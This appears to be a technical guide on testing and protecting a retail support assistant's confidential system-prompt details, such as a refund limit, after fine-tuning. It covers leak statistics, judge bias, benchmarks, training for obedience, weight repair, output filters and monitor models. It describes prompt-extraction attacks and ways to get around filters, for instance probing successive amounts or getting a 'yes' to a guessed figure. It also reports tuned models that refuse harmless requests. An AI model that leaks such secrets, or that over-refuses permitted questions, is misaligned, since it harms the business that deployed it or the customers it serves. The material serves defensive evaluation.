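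Schwarzer and Niekum's password game measures leaks more directly, using the probability that the first token of the reply is the password. This score misses leaks that come later in the reply, such as when an assistant apologises before it names the limit. The researchers checked for later leaks by sampling 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. The model leaked the password in 388 replies, and in 170 of these (44%) the password appeared only after the first token. After they trained the model against leaks, none of another 8,064 replies contained the password.

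### Checking that the assistant still does its job

The retailer also needs to know whether the tuned model still uses the secret correctly and answers harmless questions, because an assistant that refuses every request never leaks.

To test whether the assistant correctly uses the refund limit in its prompt, the tester gives it requests just below, at and just above that limit. With a limit of 163 euros, it should approve 162 and 163 and pass 164 to a supervisor. The tester should change the limit between conversations, so that a model that has memorised 150 from old chats fails. Any approval reveals something about the limit, so the tester should not count approvals as leaks.

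A password task from the online game Tensor Trust works similarly. The system prompt contains a password and tells the model to grant access only to someone who enters it. Mu and colleagues scored models on withholding the password, denying access to people without it and granting access to people who have it, then averaged the three scores. Averaging suits a benchmark but would hide the failure that matters here. A model that always withholds the password but never grants anyone access would score two thirds.

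To test for over-refusal, the tester can write questions that resemble requests for the secret but have public answers, such as the maximum parcel weight, the time limit for returns or the rules for refunds on sale items. An assistant that has become prone to refusing questions with the word "limit" will decline some of them. The tester should also compare these results with the original model's, because it may already refuse a few.

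### Working out the statistics

Suppose the retailer runs 500 probes on each model. The original leaks on 2 and the tuned model on 15, and one probe makes both of them leak:

| | Tuned model leaks | Tuned model doesn't leak |
|---|---|---|
| Original leaks | 1 | 1 |
| Original doesn't leak | 14 | 484 |

The 485 probes on which the models agree say nothing about which is worse. That leaves 15 discordant pairs, in which only one model leaked, and they split 14 to 1. If fine-tuning had made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to fall either way, like the toss of a coin. The exact McNemar test calculates the chance of a split at least this uneven:

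p = 2 × [C(15, 0) + C(15, 1)] / 2¹⁵ = 2 × (1 + 15) / 32,768 ≈ 0.001.

Here C(15, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* of the 15 pairs, and the factor of 2 allows for a difference in either direction. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for the difference. The leak rate rose by 2.6 percentage points, from 0.4% to 3.0%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1 to 4.1 points. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes free software that runs this test on a table of results, using the exact form when there are fewer than 25 discordant pairs.

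With 100 probes, the same leak rates might produce three leaks from the tuned model and none from the original. The p-value would then be 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05. If only one model leaks, it must leak on at least six probes for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the original never leaks and the tuned model leaks 1% of the time, the chance of seeing at least six leaks is 55% with 600 probes and 93% with 1,000.

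Treating the two sets of replies as unrelated would have given a p-value of about 0.002, so pairing helped little in this example. It helps more when leaks are common and some questions cause leaks in both models. According to *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025), combining pairing with averaging over several replies can reveal differences several times smaller than could otherwise be detected.

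These calculations assume 500 separate questions. If the tester had written 100 questions in five phrasings each, the results within each group would tend to be similar. With a within-group correlation of 0.5, the 500 probes would give about as much information as 500 / (1 + 4 × 0.5), or 167, independent ones. Kaplan wrote six paraphrases of each question and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. Repeated replies to one question are correlated too, and Chandrahas notes that the correct standard error can then be more than three times the naive one.

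An overall rate can also hide where the leaks are. Suppose the 500 probes were split evenly among the five kinds of conversation:

| Kind of conversation | Original, leaks in 100 | Tuned, leaks in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0 | 6 |
| Direct requests | 0 | 0 |
| Indirect requests | 1 | 2 |
| Changed output format | 1 | 5 |
| Long conversations | 0 | 2 |

A retailer that tested only direct requests would see no problem. If 97% of real conversations are ordinary and the other kinds share the rest equally, the expected leak rate in service is 5.9%, about twice the 3.0% measured in the test. But the evidence for any one row is weaker than for the total. Six leaks to none gives a p-value of 0.031, and a tester who checks five rows should require a lower p-value, because each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Holm's correction requires the smallest of five p-values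 to be below 0.01. The retailer can partly avoid this problem by choosing one main comparison in advance and running more probes for it.

A model that leaks nothing in testing may still leak in use. If the true leak rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no leaks in 300 independent probes is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is 0.99%. Zero leaks in 300 probes therefore still allows, at 95% confidence, a rate near 1%. That would be about 100 leaks a month in a shop with 10,000 monthly refund conversations. The upper bound on the rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of probes, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 probes without a leak.

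If a model has a 0.5% chance of leaking on each try, it will leak at least once in 200 tries about 63% of the time, and a test with 300 probes would miss the leak 22% of the time.

A non-significant result doesn't prove that the tuned model is safe either. Suppose the original model leaks on 2 of 500 probes and the tuned model on 4, with 3 probes where only the tuned model leaks and 1 where only the original does. The p-value is 0.63, yet the data are compatible with an increase of about 1.2 percentage points, which would quadruple the leak rate. Kaplan recommends stating how large a change the test could have missed. The retailer should decide beforehand what increase it could tolerate and run enough probes to rule out a larger one.

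Rare kinds of message are even harder to test, because a test may contain none of them. In the password game, optimised attacks made up 0.32% of the messages. At that rate, only 13% of random test sets of 44 messages would contain at least one such attack, compared with 94% of sets of 891. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes a way to estimate risk at the scale of deployment by extrapolating from the riskiest messages in a smaller test. Schwarzer and Niekum applied this method to real messages marked as toxic, to forecast how likely a reply was to open with an offensive word. It underestimated the worst case for all 11 models they tried.

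### When the judge misreads a tuned model

Fine-tuning changes a model's writing style, which may affect an automatic judge's verdicts. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on tasks including ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions answered with single letters. They then asked the models 1,840 unsafe questions and used Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe, to judge the replies.

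After Qwen3 4B was trained on ARC, Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of its replies as unsafe, up from 27.0%. For Qwen3 8B, the share rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. When the researchers read such replies, they found that many were incoherent, often just a single character, so the increases partly reflected a loss of ability rather than a loss of safety.

The conclusions also depended on which questions were used. After training on school arithmetic, Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than the original on one collection of unsafe questions and less safe on another. The researchers argue that safety scores should be read alongside capability. They recommend measuring perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability, and matching the test's format to the task the model was trained for.

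In a test of confidentiality, incoherent replies would usually make the model look better at keeping secrets than it is. A reply of just the letter C, for example, contains no canary and counts as a success. The retailer should therefore report the leak rate together with the share of replies that answer the customer sensibly. If both fall, the model may be leaking less only because it is less coherent.

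Fine-tuning can also make a model less safe in one language without a detectable change in another. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion parameters, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese, using three seeds. They then used a guard model, Qwen3Guard, to judge the answers to 291 harmful requests. The share it flagged in Korean rose from 5.2% to 17.9%, while they detected no change in English. The Korean share also rose when they left Korean out of the training data. A retailer that serves customers in several languages should test all of them, including any that its old chats don't cover.

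The team then had people read Korean answers without knowing which model had written them. For one seed, the guard measured an increase of 14.1 points. Three native speakers from outside the team found smaller increases of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 points, about 40% to 75% of the guard's figure. One of the researchers read other samples and detected no increase. The guard's flag rate for Korean answers to harmless requests was also 5.5 points higher with the tuned model. So the damage was probably real, but the guard overestimated it.

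This result complicates Kaplan's argument that a judge's errors cancel out in a before-and-after comparison as long as they are the same for both models. In one of the readings by a team member, the guard passed 98% of the original model's answers that the reader considered safe, but only 93% of the tuned model's. The effect on a leak test could be large. Suppose both models leak 1% of the time and the judge catches 90% of leaks, but its false-alarm rate is 1% for the original model and 4% for the tuned one. The measured leak rates would be 1.9% and 4.9%, and the three-point rise would come entirely from the judge's higher false-alarm rate for the tuned model.

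The retailer can estimate the judge's false-alarm rate for each model by running the same probes with no limit in the system prompt and asking the judge whether the replies reveal a limit of, for example, 163 euros. Any "yes" is a false alarm unless the model happened to guess that number. If the tuned model's replies cause more false alarms than the original model's, the retailer should have human readers make the comparison instead.

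A leak test could borrow another control from Nikkumbh and colleagues. To check whether any weight change of the same size would have had the same effect, they made two random changes, each as large as the fine-tuning's in every part of the network. The share of flagged Korean answers rose by 0.3 points with one and fell by 0.3 with the other, neither of which they could distinguish from zero. The effect therefore came from what the model had learned rather than the size of the change. A retailer with an open-weight model can create this control without any training. If random changes also made the assistant leak, cleaning up the training chats would probably not help.

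### What published benchmarks cover

Two benchmarks test whether models obey the system prompt when a user asks for something else. One is *IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which has 3,538 examples across nine tasks. In its conflict setting, a lower-ranked instruction contradicts a higher-ranked one. For example, the system prompt asks for a list of verbs and the user asks for a translation. In the aligned setting, the instructions agree. A reference setting puts everything into a single user message to measure how well the model does the task when all instructions have the same rank.

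A retailer could use these three settings to find out what kind of damage fine-tuning has done. If the tuned model's scores fall in all three, it has become worse at the tasks in general. If they fall only in the conflict setting, it has become less likely to follow the system prompt.

*IHEval* includes the password task from Tensor Trust, which has both normal login attempts and attempts to extract the password. The published scores are for models from 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4o resisted 96.7% of the extraction attempts and Llama 3.1 70B resisted 25.2%. A more strictly worded system prompt raised average resistance across the models from 33.3% to 45.2%. Adding an explanation that system messages outrank user messages did not noticeably change performance on the benchmark as a whole.

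RealGuardrails has more realistic prompts. Mu and colleagues adapted 14 system prompts from published assistants and wrote 239 test cases by hand, in which the user's request either fits the prompt or conflicts with it. These cases contain no technical tricks, so they resemble a customer's haggling more closely than *IHEval*'s extraction attempts do. But the benchmark measures obedience to many kinds of rules, such as staying on topic or avoiding certain words, so a good overall score could hide a weakness in keeping secrets.

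In a separate stress test, Mu and colleagues put between 1 and 20 rules into a system prompt. Models did reasonably well with a few rules, but their success rate approached zero as the number grew. Real prompts in their collection contained 5.1 rules on average. A retailer that tests the confidentiality instruction alone, without the advice on tone and delivery times that its deployed prompt also contains, may therefore overestimate how well the model keeps information confidential.

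General safety benchmarks are even less relevant, because they test whether a model refuses requests that are recognisably harmful in themselves, such as those for weapons or malware. A question about refunds is harmless, and the answer is confidential only because of the system prompt. Goel and colleagues found that training models on support chats could make them worse at privacy while barely changing their scores for refusing malicious tasks.

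## Training and safeguards that preserve confidentiality

Fine-tuning can also make a model follow its system prompt more closely, if the training rewards this. Researchers have shown this several times since 2024, usually with far more elaborate training than a company would do itself. The retailer can use some of their methods when it trains on its support chats. It can also try to repair the tuned model afterwards, or design its software so that an assistant that ignores its system prompt has less confidential information to disclose.

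### Training for obedience

Wallace and colleagues compared their GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they had trained on conflicting instructions, with a copy trained only on general abilities. The first model was better at protecting passwords in its system prompt, although none of its training examples involved attempts to extract one. Its robustness to the kinds of attack that the researchers had left out of training rose by up to 34%. They also tried describing the hierarchy in the system prompt, along with an order to keep passwords and keys secret, but this worked much less well. After the training, the model also refused more harmless messages, both basic questions about its system prompt and innocent requests worded like attacks.

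OpenAI published little about the data behind that experiment. Mu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a public training set to go with RealGuardrails, their benchmark of realistic system prompts. They collected 1,850 prompts that people had written for custom GPTs and for HuggingChat, a similar service. One prompt casts the model as a duck with a secret backstory, which it may reveal only to a user who types an exact phrase. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about five user messages that conflicted with it and five that were consistent with it. GPT-4o wrote the replies. For almost 10,000 of the messages, the researchers added a worse reply from a weaker model, Mistral 7B.

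They used these pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on the contrast between a good reply *y*⁺ and a bad one *y*⁻ to the same input *x*. For each pair, DPO minimises

L = −log σ( β [ log( p_new(y⁺ | x) / p_start(y⁺ | x) ) − log( p_new(y⁻ | x) / p_start(y⁻ | x) ) ] ),

where p_start is the model's probability before this training, p_new is its current probability, σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. For the refund assistant, *y*⁻ could name the limit and *y*⁺ could settle the complaint without naming it. Ordinary fine-tuning would show the model only *y*⁺, so it would get no direct signal that naming the limit is wrong.

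Training on better examples alone produced modest gains in four pretrained models, including Llama 3 8B, and adding DPO produced large further gains. The researchers also applied both steps to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a finished assistant like the one a retailer would start from. It then followed system prompts better than GPT-4o mini on every benchmark they used to measure this, including the password task from Tensor Trust. The training used about 151,000 examples and 30,000 preference pairs.

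The training did little harm to the model's usefulness. AgentDojo tests tool-using agents while an attacker plants instructions in the tool results. The original Llama completed 24.9% of the easiest tasks, compared with 31.8% after supervised fine-tuning and 28.2% after DPO. The attacker's success rate fell from 4.2% to 0.9% after supervised fine-tuning, and then to zero after DPO.

In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini, by reinforcement learning. Each task puts a rule in a high-ranking message, and a short program checks whether the reply obeys it. Several types of task involve secrets, such as a PIN, a password or hidden text in the system message. A second model, without safeguards, writes the user's message. It tests drafts on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises them, so the attacks get harder as GPT-5-Mini improves.

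A model could score well on such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the researchers added tasks in which the system message says the password isn't confidential and a refusal counts as a failure. The table shows some of the results, in percent. It uses the developer version of a test where there is one, because OpenAI now places a company's instructions in a "developer message", which ranks just below OpenAI's own system message.

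| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor Trust, password and access rules obeyed | 76 | 91 |
| Tutor keeps the answer to a maths problem secret | 97 | 99 |
| RealGuardrails, handwritten cases | 82 | 89 |
| Tensor Trust, harmless requests handled correctly | 91 | 90 |
| Wins against OpenAI's older o1 in general chat | 71 | 66 |
| User preference score | 46 | 40 |

The average over 16 tests of obedience rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The tutor test is the closest to the refund case, because the model has to help with a problem and may give hints, but must withhold the answer. GPT-5-Mini already did well on this test, so it had little room for improvement.

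The training made the model somewhat less pleasant to use (last two rows). This loss was larger when the researchers left out the tasks that penalize refusal. Average obedience was slightly higher without them, at 95.7%, but the score for handling harmless requests correctly fell from 95.0% to 83.1%, and helpfulness on safety-related conversations fell from 77.3% to 61.3%. A retailer that adds only examples of refusals to its training data could make its assistant similarly unhelpful.

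Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) improved obedience to the system prompt by training on examples very unlike normal use in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. In one example, the system prompt says to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user says to swap upper and lower case in the system prompt. The correct reply puts the user's instruction inside the tags without carrying it out. Short programs generated a right and a wrong reply for each of 9,544 such examples, and the researchers used these pairs for DPO with LoRA.

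They tested two recent open-weight models on four benchmarks, whose tasks include protecting information and access controls. They measured conflict resistance, which is a model's score when a lower-ranked message interferes divided by its score when none does. Conflict resistance rose by 34.3 percentage points for Qwen3.5-9B and by 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Adding the new examples to 6,306 existing ones from NVIDIA also worked better than the existing ones alone, by 18.0 and 10.5 points.

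Little of the gain can be explained by the models getting worse at tasks without a conflict, which would also raise the ratio. The average score on those tasks changed by only +1.7 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Gemma. In a few cases the ratio exceeded 100%, meaning the model did better with a conflict than without one, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign of overcaution. They did not test attackers who adapt to the trained models.

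Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) had less success with a simpler approach in *Control Illusion*. They put one formatting rule in the system prompt and a contradictory one in the user's message. For example, one rule required at least ten sentences and the other fewer than five. Llama 3.1 8B followed a single rule 80% of the time, but when two rules conflicted, it followed the system prompt's rule rather than the user's in only about 7% of cases. The researchers fine-tuned the model with LoRA on four kinds of conflict and tested it on two others, rotating the kinds so that each was tested. Obedience to the system prompt improved for some kinds of conflict but not consistently, even though training and testing used the same writing tasks.

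Geng and colleagues call this set-up naive, and two features may explain the weak result. First, they used supervised fine-tuning, which showed the model only correct replies, whereas Mu and colleagues got most of their gains from contrasting correct replies with bad ones. Second, 20,000 of the 23,000 training examples came from Alpaca, all with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant". Reading that prompt closely would not have helped the model produce the correct replies. Fine-tuning on Alpaca also weakened refusal in all of Cao and colleagues' main runs. A retailer that adds a few conflict examples to thousands of support chats would be training on a similar mix.

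### Whether the gains survive another fine-tune

The retailer will probably start from a model whose developer has already trained it to obey system prompts, so the retailer needs to know how much of that obedience remains after the model is fine-tuned on support chats. The successful studies don't show this, because they measured obedience right after the training that improved it.

Some indirect evidence comes from GPT-4o mini, which Mu and colleagues note was trained with OpenAI's instruction-hierarchy methods. It still had the largest privacy loss in the experiments by Goel and colleagues, whose test contained no confidentiality instruction. The hierarchy training so did not protect the model's general judgement about privacy, but the model might still have obeyed an explicit instruction to keep information confidential.

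*When Safety Routing Breaks* compared two Llama models, one trained on 256 examples of refusing and the other on 10,000. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the second gave fewer harmful replies than the first, but still gave them more than half the time. If fine-tuning weakens obedience to the system prompt in the same way, training the original model well will reduce the risk of disclosure but not eliminate it.

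To test this directly, researchers would give extra hierarchy training to one of two copies of a model, fine-tune both on the same support chats, and compare how often each leaked confidential information before and after fine-tuning. Without such a result, the retailer would do better to include examples of keeping information confidential in the same training run as its chats than to train on those examples first and hope the effect lasts.

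### Changing the training data

The simplest change is to remove the most harmful conversations from the training data. Goel and colleagues scored how far each empathetic conversation pushed the model away from privacy by taking the dot product of the model's hidden state for that conversation and the privacy direction. They removed the worst-scoring 10% and trained again. The relative drop in accuracy on PrivacyLens shrank from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1 mini.

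If GPT-4o mini started from the 84.2% accuracy in the paper's appendix, filtering cut its wrong answers from about 36% to 28%, compared with 16% before any fine-tuning. That is a useful gain for removing 300 examples, but more than half of the increase in wrong answers from fine-tuning remains. OpenAI doesn't give outsiders access to its models' hidden states, so the scores presumably came from Llama. If so, a retailer tuning Gemini could score its chats with a small open-weight model.

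The sympathetic conversations scored worst, but they may be the ones the retailer wants its assistant to learn from. The retailer would have to check whether an assistant trained on the filtered data still sounds like its staff.

Goel and colleagues also mixed the eager office-assistant replies with the cautious ones. With half of each, GPT-4o mini's relative drop in accuracy was 65% instead of 98.1%. Its accuracy would have been about 29% instead of 1.6%, so it still answered most questions wrong, even though cautious replies took up a large share of the training set. The improvement may also be partly due to the smaller share of eager replies, rather than to what the model learned from the cautious ones.

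A smaller share can be enough if the added examples directly target the behaviour to be preserved. *GR-SAP* (Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) tested this for the refusal of harmful requests. Developers seldom release their safety-training data, so the researchers had each model create a substitute by writing requests on safety-related subjects and then answering them. A second model checked the answers, and the researchers replaced the unsafe ones with safe ones, which worked better than discarding these difficult cases.

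They then replaced a share *r* of the training examples with the generated ones. This amounts to minimising

L = L_task + λ L_safety, with λ = r / (1 − r),

where each term is the average loss on one kind of example. At their usual setting of *r* = 0.1, λ is about 0.11. They trained four models on five tasks, including arithmetic and medical questions, and compared the generated examples with two public safety datasets, Aegis and BeaverTails. The figures are the average percentages of harmful replies:

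| Model | Nothing added | Aegis | BeaverTails | Generated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.95 | 2.53 | 14.01 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.28 | 3.62 | 31.60 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16.41 | 11.78 | 42.21 | 10.70 |
| Mistral 7B | 45.54 | 12.81 | 43.42 | 13.68 |

The generated examples improved all four models, though Aegis, a public dataset, helped Mistral slightly more. BeaverTails, another public dataset, made three of the models much worse. Fang and colleagues attribute the weakness of public datasets to poor checking and narrow coverage. With the generated examples, Llama's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on each of the five tasks, but Mistral lost 9 points on a test of pronoun resolution and 4 on medical questions.

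The retailer could adapt this method to confidentiality, although the study measured only harmful replies. The retailer would ask the original model to write system prompts for invented shops, each with a different confidential detail, then write customer messages and answer them as the shop's assistant. Someone would have to check the answers and correct any that reveal the confidential detail. If these conversations made up a tenth of a 3,000-example training set, there would be 300 of them and 2,700 real chats.

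The experiments on memorisation and overcaution suggest some precautions. The secret should change from one training example to the next, so that the model learns to protect whatever its prompt marks as confidential and has no single figure to memorise. Some customers should ask for information the assistant is free to give, and most of the good replies shouldn't be refusals. If the confidential limit is 85 euros and a customer with a broken 40-euro lamp asks for the most the shop can do, the assistant can offer the full 40 euros without mentioning the limit.

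These examples need a system prompt even if the retailer trains on its old chats without one. The retailer could also use the examples as the saved replies in Shi and colleagues' method, which penalises the tuned model when its predictions differ from the original model's.

### Repairing the tuned model

A company that has already fine-tuned its model can try to undo part of the damage by changing the weights directly. The simplest way is interpolation, which moves every weight some of the way back to its original value:

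θ_repaired = θ_tuned + a (θ_original − θ_tuned).

With *a* = 0 the fine-tuned model stays the same, and with *a* = 1 the company gets the original model back and loses everything the fine-tuning taught. For a model tuned with LoRA, the company only has to scale down the added matrices, using *W* + (1 − *a*)*BA* in place of *W* + *BA*.

Interpolation is useful if it reverses more of the unwanted change than of the wanted one. In the toy model of disclosure, fine-tuning raised the log-odds of a leak from −4 to −1, and the leak rate from 1.8% to 26.9%. If the log-odds changed linearly with the weights, moving the weights halfway back would give log-odds of −2.5, or a leak rate of 7.6%. That would remove more than three quarters of the increase, and the assistant might keep more than half of its new manner. But the model's behaviour may not change linearly, so the company would need to try several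 values of *a*.

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, present SafeTune, a software library that includes more refined versions of this idea. In one case study they fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on 8,000 consultations between patients and doctors. The resulting clinical assistant began to answer requests such as how to make illegal drugs. They then compared several repairs, two of which appear here, with all figures in percent:

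| Version | HarmBench requests refused | AdvBench requests refused | Medical questions correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.0 | 96.0 | 52.5 |
| Tuned | 57.5 | 81.5 | 50.6 |
| Tuned, with 20% of a safety vector added | 72.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 |
| Tuned, with layer-by-layer interpolation | 72.0 | 92.0 | 53.1 |

A safety vector is the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training. Adding a fifth of it to the tuned model restored about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench. Adding all of it broke the model, which refused only 13.5% of harmful requests and answered 20.7% of the medical questions correctly, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

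The layer-by-layer method, called SafeMerge, interpolates only in layers chosen by how well their changes fit the directions associated with safety. It also restored about half of the lost refusals on HarmBench and most of those on AdvBench in 4.3 seconds, without reducing medical accuracy. It did not fix every kind of failure, and its effect varied across the 18 requests that the researchers examined individually.

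Their second case study shows that a repair can restore general refusals without restoring a specific rule. They fine-tuned a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate for generally harmful requests fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%, but it no longer refused any requests for unfair lending, and 95.8% of its replies gave reasons based on protected attributes such as sex or religion. Repairing the weights raised general refusals to 93.5%, above the original level, but 91.7% of replies still gave such reasons, compared with 66.7% before fine-tuning. Adjusting the model's hidden states as well lowered that share to 83.3%.

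A repair aimed at harmful requests could fail to restore a confidentiality instruction for the same reason. In another method, described in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write the original model's direction for refusing back into the tuned model's weights. The change is meant to act strongly on harmful messages and hardly at all on harmless ones. A customer's question about a refund is harmless, so a method that works as intended would leave the reply unchanged, even if it disclosed confidential information.

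The researchers tested these repairs on harmful or unfair requests, not on secrets in a system prompt. Plain interpolation seems the most promising for the retailer, because it moves the whole model back towards its original behaviour and doesn't depend on finding the part that handles harm. It might weaken a memorised refund limit without removing it. The retailer would have to rerun its paired leak test on the repaired model and after any later fine-tune, since Seth and colleagues leave open whether repairs last. All of these methods require access to the model's weights, which a company that fine-tunes through a hosted service usually doesn't have.

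### Safeguards outside the model

Better training lowers the chance of a leak, but the secret is still in the model's input. OWASP recommends keeping credentials and connection strings out of the system prompt. If the retailer's prompt contained the key to its payment software, a customer who extracted the key might be able to issue refunds without going through the assistant. The program that carries out the assistant's requests can store the key instead, so the key never needs to be in the model's input.

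OWASP sees a greater risk in applications that rely on the model to check permissions than in the disclosure of such details. The retailer did this by writing in its original prompt that the assistant may approve refunds of up to 150 euros. If the payment software enforces the limit, the model no longer has to, but the customer may still learn the figure.

The retailer can go further and remove the refund limit from the prompt. Before the assistant offers a refund, it sends the order number and the amount to the refund software, which returns "approved" or "ask a supervisor". Even if fine-tuning has made the model less likely to follow instructions, it can't leak the limit from its prompt in any wording, because the limit isn't there. The assistant becomes a little clumsier, since it has to check with the software before it can plan an offer.

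The limit must also stay out of the rest of the model's input. An error message such as "amount exceeds limit of 150" would put it back in the input, and so would a policy document that states the limit, if the assistant looks it up. A model that memorised the limit from old chats can disclose it even when the input doesn't contain it.

Customers can still find the limit by asking for one amount after another. The software can prevent this by considering only one amount per order and sending any further request to a supervisor. If a customer asks for 120 euros and gets it, they learn only that the limit is at least 120.

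An output filter checks each reply before the customer sees it. The simplest kind searches for the secret. Like the canary search in a leak test, it misses rewordings and flags harmless uses of the same number. It can also reveal the secret, because a customer could ask the assistant to count from 140 to 160 euros and see where the replies stop.

A stricter filter would allow a reply to mention a sum of money only if that sum appears in the customer's order, the customer's own message or an approval from the refund software. This would stop the assistant from volunteering a limit, including an old or invented one, and the filter wouldn't have to contain the confidential limit itself. But the filter would need to recognise sums written in words, and it wouldn't catch the assistant answering "Yes" to a customer who asks "Is the limit 150?"

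A second model can check meaning as well as wording. Guo and colleagues tested such a monitor by paying 127 people to try to make GPT-5-Mini break its rules. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the version trained on IH-Challenge, although they made more attempts per task against the trained version. They succeeded in 7.1% when the trained version also had the monitor.

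The last step is less certain than the first. The percentages correspond to about 31 successes in 265 tasks without the monitor and 19 in 268 with it, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 7% of the time. On fixed sets of attacks, the monitor and similar additions did little to improve the trained model's obedience and often made it less useful. The monitor was also a copy of the model it was checking. If a retailer used its tuned model to check itself, both copies might miss the same problems, so the original model would be a better choice.

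For the refund limit, the safeguards compare as follows:

| Safeguard | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Payment software enforces the limit | Refunds above 150 euros without a supervisor | Any disclosure of the limit |
| The limit is absent from the model's input | Leaks from the prompt, however worded | A memorised or invented figure, and customers who test amounts |
| A filter searches for "150" | "€150" and "150 euros" | The figure in words, and hints |
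| A filter allows only known sums | Figures that the assistant volunteers | A "yes" to a correct guess |
| A second model reads each reply | Many rewordings and confirmations | Leaks that it misjudges |

Some confidential instructions have to stay in the prompt because the model needs them to write its replies. For example, the retailer might tell its assistant to offer a voucher before it offers money, and not to reveal this. A database can't enforce that order as naturally as the model can, and the instruction contains no figure that a filter could search for. The retailer can only train the model to keep such instructions confidential, test whether it does, have a second model check the replies for leaks, and avoid instructions that would do serious harm if a customer read them.
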